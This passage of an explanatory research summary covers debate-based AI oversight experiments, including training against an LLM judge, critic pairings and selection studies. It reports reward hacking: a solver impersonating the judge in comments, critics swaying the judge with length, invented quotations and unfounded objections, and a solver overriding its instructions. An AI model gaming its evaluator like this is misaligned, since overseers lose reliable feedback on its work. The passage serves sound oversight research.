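These rewards don't use the answer key. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy initially solved slightly fewer but soon overtook the judge, as a new model might overtake an older one that supervises it.

For comparison, the researchers trained the policy without a critic and, separately, with rewards from the answer key. These are the highest accuracies on problems not used in training:

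| Training reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key, or about 45%. More usefully, accuracy then stayed near its peak. Without a critic, accuracy fell as training continued, while the judge's scores kept rising. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so they would need luck to stop training at the right time.

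The critic also changed what the solver learned to write. Without a critic, the solver began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not learn to insert these comments, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

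Part of the longer-lasting accuracy may come from slower learning. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. These differences could postpone reward hacking even with an unhelpful critic, but they don't easily explain the higher peak. The estimate of the peak is based on three runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run with the answer key. The calculation also somewhat overstates statistical confidence by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

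### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic gets a higher reward when the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because their length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to produce this result unless developers restrict the players. The team limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and penalised the critic for exceeding the limit.

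The limit made training stable but can stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. It also didn't make the critic honest. In the main experiment, the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely confirmed them, and it sometimes quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. Rewards also overrode the solver's instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong final answers, it learned to ignore that instruction and solve the problems.

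Training the critic to be truthful was difficult even when the correct answers were available. In a separate experiment, the critic quickly learned to classify solutions as right or wrong, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely.

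They also tested a weaker judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its explanation to 50 words. Policies exploited it sooner. This is compatible with both accounts of reward hacking, since weakening the judge reduces its ability and also widens the gap. A critique helped the weaker judge, and letting the solver reply helped more, making the policy nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a single critique. But the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the solver responded with accusations and text in capital letters. With the normal judge, adding the solver's reply brought no benefit.

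### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at what makes a critique useful, without doing any training. In their experiment, a strong model solved programming or logic problems, and a weaker judge decided whether each solution was right. The judge saw either the solver's defence of its answer or a debate between the solver and a critic, which was free to agree with the solver.

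They measured the judge by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying right answers and one for identifying wrong ones. An F1 score combines precision and recall. They also read samples of the judge's correct verdicts to see how often it had checked the answer for itself.

| Solver and critic / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with critic (points) | Judge checked for itself, without critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic |
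|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B / 20B | programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic clearly helped in the first three pairings, although a simpler prompt halved the gain in the first pairing to 7.3 points. Most of the gain in these pairings came from catching errors. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the gain, and later rounds added nothing measurable.

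In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its claims instead of checking them. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

The researchers' paper reports that a judge's raw ability does not predict whether debate helps. Their post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, rewritten in June 2026, says that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of capability. Five pairings are consistent with either claim. A gap between critic and judge seems useful here, because a critic with no more knowledge than the judge has nothing to add.

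### Selecting answers instead of training

The research group Arcadia Alignment studied debate in 2026 by selecting among answers, which is much simpler than training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. After reading a critique, a weaker judge estimated the chance that the solution was correct. The researchers then favoured solutions with high estimates, much as training would, and could separately favour the critiques that lowered the estimates most.

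Suppose the judge gives solution A a 90% chance of being right and solution B 80%. After critiques, these estimates drop to 40% for A and 70% for B, so adding a critic changes the choice from A to B.

On programming problems and formal proofs, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval made the chosen solutions less accurate, though adding a critic reduced this effect. On visual puzzles, selecting for the judge's approval raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. A reply from the solver helped further on programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs, where letting the solver think for longer worked better than debate.

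Choosing the most damaging critiques had no measurable benefit beyond that of ordinary critiques. The main results cover only 28 questions across the three tasks, so a small benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. The critics also had no private reasoning, and they sometimes raised and withdrew several objections before finding a real error, which may have made the judge distrust them.

### Why the debate experiments disagree

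Arcadia Alignment's result suggests that an untrained critic is enough. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, however, policies trained with a fixed critic did no better than those trained without one, and sometimes did worse. The results probably differ because selection can only choose among solutions that the model already writes, while training can produce new kinds of solution. A policy in training can therefore learn what a fixed critic overlooks and repeat it on every problem. A critic trained alongside the policy can learn to catch what it used to miss.

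Kenton and colleagues also found signs that tricks for fooling a judge carry over easily to new problems. When trained on only a fifth of the training problems, policies rewarded by the answer key did much worse on new problems, but policies rewarded by a judge convinced it almost as well on new problems as on old ones. The researchers suggest that a judge makes the same errors on many questions, whereas each kind of maths problem needs its own skills.

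Kenton and colleagues describe a less encouraging result from another 2026 experiment in debate training. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with unfounded objections. Both can happen together because, even if the judge rejects most right answers, the solver still gets more reward for being right as long as the judge rejects wrong answers more often.

Kenton and colleagues blame the easy task in that experiment. The policy, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, could already solve most of the problems, and the judge could already assess most of the answers. They think this is why the other team had to cap the policy's reasoning at 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. On easy problems, a critic finds few real errors and can win mainly by exaggerating. But Kenton and colleagues' own critic also dominated the debate on harder problems until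 they limited how much it could write, so the rules of the debate may matter as much as the task's difficulty.

The critic's advantage over the judge probably matters in training too. In Google DeepMind's study, the same model served as policy and critic, so the critic could improve along with the solutions it criticised, while the judge did not change. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that critiques should become more useful as the critic's advantage grows, provided the judge keeps checking them. Google DeepMind's weakened judge often believed false claims instead of checking them.

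All of these debates concerned problems with answers that a program could check, and the judge could work through a calculation or test an objection against the code. Essays and research plans offer fewer such checks, and a critic can nearly always find something in them to object to. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on these tasks, which are also where developers most need AI feedback.
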